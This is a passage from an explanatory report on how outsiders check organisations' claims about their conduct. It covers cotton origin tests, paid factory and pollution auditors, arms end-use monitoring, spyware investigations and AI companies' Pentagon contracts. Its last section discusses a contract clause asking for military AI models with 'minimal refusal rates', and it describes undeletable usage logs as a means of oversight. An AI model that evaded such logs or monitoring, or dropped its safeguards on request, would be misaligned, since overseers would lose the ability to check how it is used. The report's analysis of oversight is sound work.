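Laboratory tests can check some of those records. The proportions of heavier and lighter atoms, or isotopes, in cotton vary with the climate and soil where it grew, so a laboratory can compare a shirt with samples from known regions. DNA tests can identify the type of cotton or detect a DNA marker that a supplier added to the fibre. These tests work less well when a mill has blended cotton from several places, and dyeing and finishing damage DNA. Isotope tests also need reference samples, which are hard to collect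 in Xinjiang. Neither test can detect working conditions, but either can expose a false certificate of origin. No similar test exists for intelligence reports, because text that an analyst has rewritten seldom keeps a trace of the model that drafted it.

The law also lets CBP stop a garment sewn in one country from fabric woven in another if any of the cotton came from Xinjiang. In Kharon's figures, China and Vietnam each accounted for 34% of the inspected shipments, with Malaysia also near the top. So CBP was looking well beyond direct trade with China, but its figures cannot show how many banned goods got through, or how far manufacturers have split their production, sending traceable goods to the United States and the rest to countries with weaker rules. Splitting production this way would satisfy American law without changing anything in Xinjiang.

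### Who loses when the evidence is missing

The American minerals rule and the Uyghur Act require companies to answer similar questions about similar supply chains. A manufacturer that cannot trace its tin can still comply with the minerals rule by saying so, but under the Uyghur Act an importer that tells CBP it cannot trace its cotton loses the shipment. The importer therefore has a strong reason to obtain the records before it buys.

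Presuming against importers works because the government controls their entry to the American market and they can usually buy from someone else. But if Congress presumed that military customers were misusing an AI model unless its maker proved otherwise, the company would lose whenever the evidence was classified, even if the use was innocent. It might leave the market to less scrupulous competitors, or make no public claims about use, much as manufacturers avoided the words "DRC conflict free".

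A presumption makes more sense when it falls on whoever can create the record. For government use of AI, that is usually the agency or the contractor that hosts the model for it. Microsoft put the burden on the customer in the Unit 8200 case, though on a small scale. A legislature could do the same by refusing to fund a system unless the agency can show an inspector who used it and for what. La Poste could not write its missing minutes afterwards, but any company that read the judgment would know to keep minutes in future.

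## When do paid auditors report what they find?

French judges and American customs officers expect companies to produce evidence of their conduct, and companies often pay auditors for it. An auditor who wants another contract has a reason to please the client. Much of the best evidence on how this affects audit reports comes from clothing factories and polluting plants in South Asia, where others later examined sites that auditors had passed.

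### Two factories that passed

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind locked exits. The Italian company RINA had certified the factory on 20 August under SA8000, a standard for working conditions, according to *Q & A* (2012) from Social Accountability International, the nonprofit behind the standard.

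According to Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster*, two inspectors certified that the Karachi factory met the SA8000 standard in nine areas, including health and safety. But Zaheer (2012), in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*, describes the SA8000 audit as one of a company's "policies, procedures and documentation", and a factory can have a good fire policy on file even if a door downstairs is locked.

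RINA maintains that the factory complied at the time of the audit, about two months before the fire, and that conditions changed afterwards. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked there for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights network, that the factory installed fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came. Both accounts could be true. KiK, a German retailer that bought from the factory, said in a statement that a third party had audited the factory four times "until no fire safety findings were left" (reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*). The last of those audits was nine months before the fire.

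In April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,130 people. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had audited Phantom Apparel, one of the five clothing factories inside. ECCHR, a human rights legal centre, notes in *More for show than safety* that a member of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a business association whose audit method TÜV used, had commissioned the audit. So a company other than the factory had ordered it. TÜV said afterwards that the method did not cover fire and building safety (Human Rights Watch, 2018) and that nobody had asked it to inspect the structure (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Social audits in the textile industry*).

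The audit's scope explains only part of the failure. The Clean Clothes Campaign says the audit report described the building as being of "good construction quality", so a buyer who read it would have been reassured about something TÜV later said it had not examined. Campaigners also accused TÜV of missing child labour, which social audits normally cover.

### The Gujarat experiment

A disaster shows that an audit failed, but researchers in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, were able to measure how often audits fail. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons and sample the plant's air emissions and waste water.

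The system had strong safeguards on paper. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor whose reports proved inaccurate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. The three-year limit didn't prevent lenient audits, because a plant could replace one lenient auditor with another, and a reputation for leniency brought in business.

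Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the board in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in one audit category in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

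- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
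- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, which let the researchers compare reported with measured pollution in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for particles in the air, but the back-checks found that only 41% were. Auditors reported that 73% of plants were just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. This pattern suggests that many auditors wrote down a figure that would pass without attracting attention.

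Across all pollutants, about 84% of readings passed under the old system, while the back-checks suggested that only 56% should have. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, so up to nine in ten passes were correct under it, compared with at most two in three under the old one. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often at plants that had not hired them, so the auditors' character does not explain the difference.

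About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This pattern is probably because the board usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had little to fear from an honest auditor.

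Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not say how much each contributed. The pollution auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. The experiment ran for only two years, and they acknowledged that back-checkers might eventually have colluded with auditors. The changes also did not stop plants from skipping audits, and about three in ten filed none in a given year under either system.

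Gujarat later adopted half of the package. 3ie, which funded the evaluation, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the board introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. By 2019 it had not introduced on-site rechecks, and its own officials were reviewing the audit reports. The rechecks may be essential, since Duflo and colleagues had warned that without them a plant could undo the effect of a higher fee by paying the auditor on the side.

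### What 16,795 factory audits recorded

Hardly anyone rechecks factory audits for clothing and electronics brands, so researchers have had to look for patterns in the auditors' records. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, using the 2004 to 2009 records of one of the world's largest social auditing companies. Its statistical model compared audits of the same factory, so that lasting differences in conditions between factories would not distort the results. The model also adjusted for factors such as the size of the audit team and whether the visit was a repeat. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

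| Circumstance | Change in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, and not the buyer | 0.6 fewer (8%) |
| A team member had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| All-male team, compared with an all-female one | 0.35 fewer |
| All-male team, compared with a mixed one | Nearly 0.5 fewer |
| Each extra in-house training course taken by the best-trained member | 0.14 more |
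| A longer-serving auditor on the team | More, but the gain shrinks with each year |
| A team member with a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| An unannounced visit | 0.2 more, which may be chance |

These differences look small beside the ones in Gujarat, but the two studies measured different things. The Gujarat researchers knew the true pollution level, while Short and colleagues could only compare one kind of audit with another, and even an audit that the buyer pays for may miss a great deal. Short and colleagues' measure also counts a locked exit and a badly stocked first-aid box as one violation each, so an auditor who left out only the locked exit would barely change the total.

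The same pattern could have arisen if an auditing firm had sent its more lenient teams to better factories. Managers told the researchers that they assigned teams mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, and a further statistical test for this problem did not change the results. Few of the firms' clients tried to influence the choice of team. The effect of repeat visits is the easiest to remedy because clients can request a new team at almost no cost, although some managers preferred to send auditors back because they worked faster in a factory they knew.

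### Workers as monitors

Even an honest, well-trained auditor can report only what the factory shows on the day of the audit. Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their audits under both systems, and could have run their filters harder on those days. Some factories may also have bribed compliance auditors to overlook problems, as the anti-corruption group Transparency International Bangladesh alleged in 2023, according to The Daily Star's *10 years after Rana Plaza disaster*.

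Workers are in the factory on days when auditors are not. They know whether managers lock the doors at night and when the fire extinguishers appear, but they may lose their jobs if they tell anyone. Auditors whom Short and colleagues interviewed also said that factory workers, who are mostly women, speak more openly to female auditors. Worker-led monitoring tries to use workers' knowledge by giving them and their unions a formal role in inspections, protected by a contract with the brands. The WSR Network, which promotes this approach, presents the agreement that followed the Rana Plaza collapse as an example in *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2020).

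### The Bangladesh Accord

About 40 clothing brands signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* in May 2013 with two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. It was a binding contract, unlike the codes of conduct that brands normally attach to their orders. It required a chief safety inspector who was "independent of and not concurrently employed by companies, trade unions or factories" (Bangladesh Accord, 2013). Qualified engineers examined the buildings, wiring and fire exits, and the brands paid for the programme jointly.

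The Accord also let outsiders see the names of all the factories, written inspection reports, repair plans and quarterly totals, according to a summary by the Retail Council of Canada (2018). Factories had to set up safety committees with half the seats held by workers chosen by their union or by election, and workers could take complaints to the inspector.

Factories and brands both faced penalties. A factory that refused to make repairs lost its customers, and Just Style reported in 2019 that the Accord had barred 133 factories from business with its brands. The unions could take a brand to arbitration, and they did so against two brands in 2016. Both cases closed in July 2018 after settlements in which the brands paid more than $2.3 million towards repairs, according to *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) by IndustriALL, one of the unions. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's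 *Settlement of Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) announced the outcome without naming the brands.

In June 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body, took over the inspections. It publishes what factories report about their repairs alongside what its inspectors have confirmed. The figures below, from its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026), cover 1,773 factories as of 30 June 2026.

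| Hazard | Number found | Corrected, according to factories | Corrected, confirmed by inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fire, electrical and structural hazards | 156,325 | 88% | 81% |
| Escape routes | 25,559 | 89% | 75% |
| Fire alarms | 3,324 | 66% | 55% |
| Sprinklers and other fire suppression | 2,896 | 63% | 52% |
| Strengthening of the building | 12,428 | 79% | 74% |
| Boilers | 23,871 | 73% | 13% |

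The gap for boilers does not show that factories lied, because inspectors began regular follow-up visits for boilers only in June 2025. But it shows how little anyone would know about boilers from the factories' reports alone. After thirteen years, the other results are mixed. Inspectors have confirmed the repair of more than 126,000 hazards, but have yet to confirm almost half the corrections to fire alarms and suppression systems. Some of that work is recent, since inspectors found about 60,000 of the hazards in later inspections. International Accord's *Progress at Covered Factories in Bangladesh* notes that the method of calculation changed in January 2026. These rates are therefore not comparable with earlier ones, such as the 91% reported for initial findings in January 2023.

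The Daily Star reported that the council, unlike the Accord, cannot legally force brands to stop buying from a factory that makes no progress. When the council took over, about 1,000 of some 1,700 factories were behind schedule. The programme had no comparison group, so nobody can say how many of the repairs the factories would have made without it. It covers only safety, so a factory with a perfect safety record might still cheat its workers of their wages.

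### Who picks, pays, rechecks and publishes

Someone other than the company being audited should pick the auditor. Gujarat used a lottery and the Accord used a committee of brands and unions, so the factory had no say in either case. Whoever picks the auditor should also define the questions, with advice from people who would suffer if the answer were wrong. Workers at Rana Plaza, for example, would have asked whether the building was safe. The individual auditors should also change periodically, although rotation achieved little under Gujarat's old rules because the client still chose the replacement.

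The auditor's fee should come from a common fund, at a rate fixed in advance that covers the cost of doing the work properly. The industry can still supply the money, as it did in Bangladesh, provided that no company can withhold or reduce a fee because it dislikes the result. The evidence for this rule is good but not precise, because the Gujarat experiment changed other things along with the payer, and the 8% difference in factory audits is only a correlation.

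A second examiner should recheck a random sample of the auditors' work, and the auditors' pay should depend on what the recheck finds. This costs more and embarrasses people, which may be why Gujarat left it out. Smelter audits in the minerals trade had a similar gap, since assessors relied on tags from mines they did not visit.

The auditor, not the client, should publish the findings, including what the audit left out. This recommendation has the weakest evidence of the four. Researchers in Gujarat did not test the effect of publication. Reports there went to a regulator that could close plants, and pollution fell without any publicity. Publication probably matters most when no such regulator exists, as in Bangladesh, where buyers and unions could act on a factory's report. For a classified system, the nearest substitute would be to send the full report to an official who can impose a penalty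 and to publish the report's scope and conclusion.

When a company hires its own reviewer, as Microsoft did when it commissioned a review from a law firm it chose, it breaks the rules on who picks and who pays the reviewer. It usually breaks the other two rules as well, but it can fix those on its own. Before the work starts, it can give the reviewer the right to publish and let an outside body choose a second reviewer to re-examine a sample. Fixing the first two would require several AI companies to pay into a fund and accept whichever reviewer it assigned them. A company that expects a bad result has little reason to join.

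Even when a company pays its reviewer, a finding against the company is useful evidence. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit. Those reports were probably true, because the auditors had no reason to invent violations by the clients who paid them.

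## How are foreign governments' promises about arms and spyware checked?

A Bangladeshi factory that kept the Accord's inspectors out would have lost its customers. Governments are harder to inspect because they decide who may enter their territory and bases. States that export weapons have nevertheless asked buyers for promises for decades, and a few send people to check. Spyware resembles AI more closely than weapons do, since it is software that companies sell to police forces and secret services. The best evidence of how customers use it has come from the people they targeted.

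### What the buyer signs

A state that buys weapons usually signs an end-user certificate, in which it names the final user and promises not to pass the weapons on without the exporting state's consent. When the US government makes the sale itself, the buyer agrees in the sale agreement to use the weapons only for their intended purpose, to ask before transferring them, and to guard them about as well as the United States would, according to GAO's *Human Rights* (2025). The agreement also mentions humanitarian and human rights law, but under its standard terms that mention adds no legal obligation.

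Foreign governments that buy US arms promise to use them only for purposes permitted by the Arms Export Control Act, which include internal security and legitimate self-defence. The Act does not mention human rights or define harm to civilians as misuse, and State Department officials told GAO that harming civilians would not necessarily count as misuse. As with "all lawful purposes" in OpenAI's contract, a buyer could do much that the public would object to without breaking its promise.

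### Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry

The Act requires the president to run a monitoring programme that gives reasonable assurance, as far as practicable, that buyers keep these promises, including the promise about purpose. The State Department and the Defense Department each run such a programme.

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers sales that private companies make under a government licence. It is part of the policy office of the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which regulates those sales (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Officials check whether a buyer exists, ordered the goods, received them and stores them safely. They can check before granting a licence, before shipment or after delivery. In the 2025 fiscal year they began more than 390 checks in 82 countries, up from 292 in 70, according to *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*, a summary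 of the annual figures by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. They closed more than 350 cases and judged 27% of them unfavourable. The firm's earlier summaries put the unfavourable share at more than a third for 2024 (*Defense export checks find continued problems*) and just under a third for 2021 (*Defense export checks find more problems*).

| Leading reasons for an unfavourable result | 2024 | 2025 |
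|---|---|---|
| The foreign party refused to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Officials had damaging information about the party or thought it unreliable | 27 | 29 |
| Officials could not confirm the order or the delivery | 10 | 20 |
| Officials could not confirm that the party existed | 1 | 9 |
| The party lacked secure storage | 11 | 5 |

The share of unfavourable results does not measure how often American arms go astray, because officials choose cases partly with a watch list of about 295,000 names and so look where they already expect trouble. The regional figures also swing widely. The unfavourable share in South and Central Asia rose from 17% to 50% in a year, but the region had only about 16 checks, or 4% of those begun.

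The first line of the table matters more because a refusal counts as an unfavourable result. The State Department can respond by denying a licence or adding the party to the watch list, and officials do not have to prove that the weapons were diverted.

The Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme covers arms that the US government sells or gives to other governments. Staff at American embassies must make at least one routine check every quarter, usually while visiting a base for some other reason. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which runs the programme, uses "enhanced" monitoring for sensitive items, with inspections of the storage site and inventories by serial number. The National Law Review lists night-vision devices, shoulder-fired air defence missiles, drones and secure communications equipment among the items covered in 2020.

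GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes an official who checked the seals on missile containers and opened any container with a broken seal to look for tampering. These checks are a good way to tell whether a missile is still there and whether anyone has taken it apart to copy it. Since 2022, however, a buyer in a war zone has been able to count the missiles itself and report the result.

### Custody and conduct

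Neither programme checks what buyers do with the weapons. GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022) reports that, according to Defense officials, Golden Sentry is designed to verify that recipients still have the equipment and protect it. The officials relied mainly on other people's reports to learn of misuse, but had not considered looking into the reports that GAO found. Guatemalan officials had used American jeeps to intimidate US embassy staff. Honduran military police had reportedly used American rifles to injure and kill civilians, and neither department investigated.

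GAO recommended that the Defense Department evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance about how weapons are used. The department agreed, but by December 2025 it was still arranging the study. It had told senators that monitoring operational use was "not feasible", according to a letter posted on Vote Smart from Senator Elizabeth Warren and two colleagues. It cited the volume of weapons, too few staff, no access to areas of fighting, and the danger to its people. More money could address only one or two of these problems.

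Even violations that come to light often have no consequences. By February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking 158 possible breaches of transfer agreements. Embassy staff had found many of them, but 12 came from news stories or social media and 15 from the buyers. The State Department must investigate such cases and report serious ones to Congress, and it had reported three since 2019. GAO picked 12 incidents to examine, and the State Department could document its findings for only two. One official did not remember an allegation that a terrorist organisation had obtained an American military vehicle. While the incidents GAO examined were under investigation, the United States approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved.

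Custody checks also fail during wars, when they are most useful. The US Department of Defense (DoD) Inspector General published its *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) in December 2025. Before the war in Gaza, the department had records for 69% of the items in Israel that required enhanced monitoring, but by November 2024 it had them for 44% (Noury, 2025). Officials could not track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, because Israel had already sent much of the equipment into action. Understaffing was part of the cause. Monitoring in Ukraine improved markedly during the war there once the United States added staff and checks (The Intercept, 2025).

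The State Department has one process aimed at conduct. Since August 2023 it has collected reports of civilian harm that may involve American weapons, but only from US government staff, so the United Nations and monitoring groups cannot submit theirs. By April 2025 it had received 634 reports, including one batch of 472 incidents, and 571 were still at the first of three stages. Officials estimated that a case takes about 100 hours. At that rate, the five people assigned to the work would need nearly six years to clear the first-stage backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

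### Swiss and German inspectors

Switzerland began inspecting exported weapons after Swiss hand grenades turned up in the Syrian civil war in 2012. The United Arab Emirates had bought them and given them to Jordan, according to The Swiss Times' *India shows Swiss inspectors weapons mainly by video* (2024). Since November 2012, the Swiss government has been able to require buyers to allow inspections, as a condition of an export licence, to check that they have kept their promise not to re-export. *Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial im Jahr 2024* (2025), published by SECO, the economic affairs agency that licenses the exports, lists 65 inspections in 40 countries by the end of 2024, or between five and six a year. In 2024, Swiss war materiel went to 60 countries, and SECO's inspectors visited six countries.

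Two recent inspections went badly. In India in November 2023, inspectors could physically examine only a small part of the weapons. They saw others by video call, though one call failed because the internet connection was too weak. SECO called the result unsatisfactory but had no evidence that India had passed anything on. In Jordan in February 2025, the hosts refused to show some weapons and there was "no trace" of others, according to Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors*. Both results became public because the Swiss broadcaster SRF requested the inspection reports under Switzerland's freedom of information law.

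The Swiss Federal Audit Office has doubted that trips abroad are the best use of Switzerland's inspectors. It wanted SECO to shift resources to audits of Swiss manufacturers, which SECO may inspect at any time. It also found routes that a visit to the first buyer would not necessarily expose. Swissinfo reported that pistol parts had reached Saudi Arabia through the United States, and tanks had reached Qatar through Canada.

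Germany started similar checks in 2017, beginning with India. The buyer has to agree to them in its end-use certificate before Germany will license the export. They apply mainly to small arms going to countries outside the EU, NATO and a few close partners. BAFA, which also enforces the Supply Chain Act, does the inspections. It has made far fewer visits than the Swiss, and the German government reported that the first visits found the weapons where they should be.

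Both countries' right to inspect rests on the buyer's promise, so it disappears if the exporter stops asking for one. On 29 November 2026, 54.3% of Swiss voters approved an amendment that eases arms exports, particularly to 36 partner states. Buyers will no longer have to sign a non-re-export declaration in every case (Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026)). The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial* (2026) now provides that the government "can" require one when foreign policy, neutrality or security calls for it. Supporters argued that the Swiss arms industry needed the change to stay competitive (Keaten's *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (2026)). Sales staff at an AI company that insisted on inspecting its customers would make the same argument.

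### Promises about the law of war

In February 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 20 (NSM-20). It required governments that received certain American-funded weapons to promise in writing to use them in accordance with international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in war) and not to arbitrarily block humanitarian aid. A minister or someone more senior normally had to sign. The seven countries then at war (Colombia, Iraq, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Somalia and Ukraine) had 45 days to sign, and all did. Ramming Chappell (2024), in *Can Biden's New Arms Transfer Policy Be More Than an Empty Promise?*, warned that the memorandum risked producing another written promise with little effect.

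The State Department judged each assurance on the signatory's authority and credibility, and on whether past practice suggested that the government would comply. Its *Report to Congress under Section 2 of the National Security Memorandum* (May 2024) found all seven assurances credible and reliable. The report also concluded that it was "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with humanitarian law or with best practice for protecting civilians, but it reached no definitive conclusion on any single strike. Just Security's *Key Takeaways from Biden Administration Report on Israeli Use of US Weapons* cites former officials' criticism that the department had conspicuously avoided specific legal findings, which left it free to keep supplying the weapons.

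The department explained that assessing a strike may require information that only the force that carried it out has. The same problem applies to almost any outside check on an army. The department had intelligence and operational data that no charity or newspaper has, but it had no staff on the ground in Gaza. Israel had shared some details of its targeting, but not enough to show whether American weapons were used in the incidents under dispute.

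Regardless of what Israel disclosed, the department considered it likely that American aircraft were involved in some of the incidents, because all of Israel's crewed attack aircraft are of American origin.

By February 2025 the State Department had collected 67 assurances under NSM-20 and accepted 66. President Trump revoked the memorandum on 21 February, while officials were still reviewing the last assurance. The Arms Control Association covered the revocation as part of a wider retreat from human rights conditions on arms sales. GAO found that the department had not paused any transfers because of NSM-20. The memorandum allowed the government to demand assurances for services as well as weapons, but as of May 2024 it had not designated any services.

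### NSO's reports and the phones

Spyware companies, like AI companies, make public claims about how customers use their products. NSO Group, an Israeli firm, sells Pegasus, which takes over a phone and copies its messages, calls and location. In its first transparency report, in June 2021, NSO stated that it sold only to states, had 60 customers in 40 countries, and had disconnected five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse, losing more than $100 million in revenue. It did not name the customers or describe the cases, so readers could not check these claims.

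Three weeks later Amnesty International and Forbidden Stories, a journalists' network, published the results of a joint investigation with news organisations. They had a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected. NSO denied any connection to the list. Amnesty's technicians examined 67 phones whose numbers were on it and found signs of Pegasus on 37, of which 23 had been infected and 14 showed signs of an attempted infection.

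Amnesty's method relies on records that the phone keeps for its own purposes. An iPhone logs which programs have used its data connection, and Amnesty found program names that did not belong to Apple. They appeared within moments of events such as a visit to a web address that Amnesty had already linked to NSO. Amnesty published the method and released software that lets others repeat the test. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that had been tracking Pegasus since 2016, independently reviewed and confirmed the method.

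Finding no traces of spyware on a phone is weak evidence that no government targeted it. The tests on the other 30 phones were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the phone, and Android phones keep fewer of the records that testers need. When a test does find spyware, it identifies the software and the date more firmly than the customer, so researchers usually have to infer which government was responsible from the choice of victims.

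NSO had said publicly that its technology was not associated in any way with the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018. Amnesty found traces of Pegasus on the phone of his fiancée, Hatice Cengiz, dating from four days after his death. This does not strictly contradict NSO, because it concerns another person's phone after the murder, but it makes the denial much less reassuring. Outsiders already had a reason to doubt it, because Citizen Lab had reported in October 2018 that it found Pegasus on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in close contact with Khashoggi.

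The other independent record belonged to WhatsApp, which NSO's customers had used as a route into phones. WhatsApp found the attack on its own servers in 2019, notified about 1,400 people, and sued. NSO argued that it only supplied Pegasus and that its customers operated it. Court papers unsealed in late 2024 contradicted this. NSO's own staff testified that a customer entered a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. According to WhatsApp's filings, NSO had also cut off ten customers for abuse, although some of those cutoffs may have come after the 2021 report. One exhibit listed the targets by country, with 456 in Mexico.

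In December 2024 the judge found NSO liable and penalised it for failing to hand over its source code properly. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in May 2025, but the judge later cut most of that award. By then the lawsuit had produced sworn evidence on questions that NSO's voluntary reports had not covered.

### Paragon and the Italian logs

Paragon, another Israeli spyware company, presented itself as the responsible alternative to NSO. In January 2025 WhatsApp told about 90 people that Paragon's product, Graphite, had targeted them. They included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, and Italian activists who rescue migrants at sea. Paragon ended its contracts with Italy in February.

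In June an Italian parliamentary committee that oversees the secret services reported that the services had used Graphite on two of the activists with legal authorisation, but it found no evidence that they had used it on Cancellato. Paragon then told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that it had offered Italy a way to determine whether anyone had used its system against him, and that it had ended the contracts because Italy refused. Italy's intelligence coordination office replied that letting a private foreign company into its records would have damaged its standing with other services. It also disputed that Paragon alone had decided to end the contracts.

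Both positions are reasonable. An intelligence service cannot easily open its operations to a supplier, and a supplier that cannot check has no basis for vouching for its customer. Paragon treated the refusal as a reason to stop supplying, much as Blue Lantern does. It gave up the customer, but Cancellato still did not know who had targeted him.

Unlike Paragon, the committee could look at the records. According to its report, every use of Graphite leaves an entry in a log on the customer's server. Paragon cannot read the log, and the customer cannot delete entries from it. An overseer with legal access can therefore examine what happened without the supplier seeing any secrets. But the committee could check only the Italian services. A week later, Citizen Lab confirmed Graphite on the iPhones of another Fanpage journalist, Ciro Pellegrino, and a second European journalist, and linked both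 to the same unnamed customer. It could not confirm an infection on Cancellato's Android phone.

Paragon's response was close to what the US State Department recommended in its September 2020 guidance for companies that sell products or services with surveillance capabilities to foreign governments. The department advised companies to study the buyer's human rights record and laws before a sale, and to write safeguards into the contract, including the right to withhold updates and support after misuse. It also advised them to take complaints after the sale and report publicly on how they handle those complaints. The guidance is voluntary and covers only sales to foreign governments, so it does not apply to an AI company's sales to the Pentagon.

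### What carries over to AI

Most arms inspection methods depend on physical objects. An inspector can count missiles by serial number and find that three are missing, but an agency could keep every account and every copy of an AI model as agreed and still use them to profile protesters. Inspectors could check that only authorised units have access, as they do under Golden Sentry. This would help test a claim such as OpenAI's about the NSA, but very little else.

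Two practices would transfer more easily to AI companies. They could count a refused check as an unfavourable result and publish the number of refusals, as the State Department does, without revealing anything about a customer's operations. They could also build a log like Graphite's, which the customer holds but cannot erase. The Italian committee could use such a log only because it had the legal power to demand it, and a company cannot create that power in a contract.

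The victims' evidence is much harder to replace. Pegasus had to enter a phone to work, so it left traces on the victim's device. A model that reads purchased location records or summarises intercepted calls leaves no such traces, so the people it describes have nothing to take to a laboratory. Some uses of AI would leave traces with their targets, such as computer break-ins, deceptive messages and networks of fake accounts, and researchers already collect these. For other uses, the nearest equivalent to WhatsApp would be another company with its own records, such as the broker that sold the location data or the cloud company that stored it. Microsoft's bills provided this kind of evidence about Unit 8200. A broker could show that an agency had bought the data, but not which model had read it.

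Investigators also cannot infer whose AI model was used in the way the State Department inferred that Israel had used American aircraft. The State Department could do so because the United States had supplied all of Israel's aircraft. Several companies now supply AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, so even if investigators proved that an agency used AI in an operation, each company could still say that the model was probably someone else's.

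## What do contracts and public records reveal about AI companies' claims?

Outsiders who can't link an operation to one company's model can still try to find out what each company agreed to. They can request the companies' federal contracts under FOIA, although agencies can black out military secrets and confidential business information.

The Intercept, an American news site, sued under that law with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The four companies had signed the deals in July 2025 to build prototypes. Before The Intercept obtained these records, the public had little beyond an announcement by the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO, 2025), which named the companies, gave a $200 million ceiling for each and described the work in general terms.

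The released pages show that the companies could learn more about military work than their public statements suggest. All four agreements provide for an exchange of information, and the Pentagon could brief the companies on its "operational missions and threats" to help them develop suitable products. Company engineers and policy staff were to join officials in simulated scenarios. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what part Claude played in the Minab strike. The agreements don't contradict him, because a briefing on missions in general would not cover one missile, but they did give the companies an official channel for asking questions.

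### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

A released amendment to OpenAI's agreement, numbered P00003, listed work on "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. It defined them as models for national security use that "have minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes The Intercept's attempts to find out whether OpenAI had signed the amendment.

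The request covered only final, signed documents, and nobody had marked the released document as a draft. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the released document was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that confirmation.

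A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested that the document might be a draft. He promised to explain fully how FOIA officers came to release it, but stopped replying. Days later the lawyer wrote that it was not the final version and that the government would supply the "correct document", but gave no definite date. The government had not supplied it when The Intercept published its account in September.

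OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had "never agreed" to such language, and that the Department had proposed it in an earlier draft but removed it when OpenAI objected. The Pentagon's spokesperson said only that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which would also be true if the two sides had signed the clause on 6 February and replaced it three weeks later.

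OpenAI may well be right, since a draft and a final amendment can carry the same number. The signature of 6 February shows that OpenAI accepted something called P00003, but the public can't tell what without the signed text. Even the government's lawyer got it wrong at least once. The 27 February amendment, which covers classified networks, has a section with the same heading on mission models, but the government blacked out all of its text.

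If "minimal refusal rates" meant only that the model should stop declining ordinary military work, the clause would matter less than it first appears. The consumer version of ChatGPT won't help rank targets for drone strikes, and an army would have no use for a model that refuses such work. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks the phrase probably means few safeguards or none. Either way, if the model seldom refuses, the classifiers and the staff have to enforce OpenAI's red lines. By September, officials were describing early deployments of "military-tuned" models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

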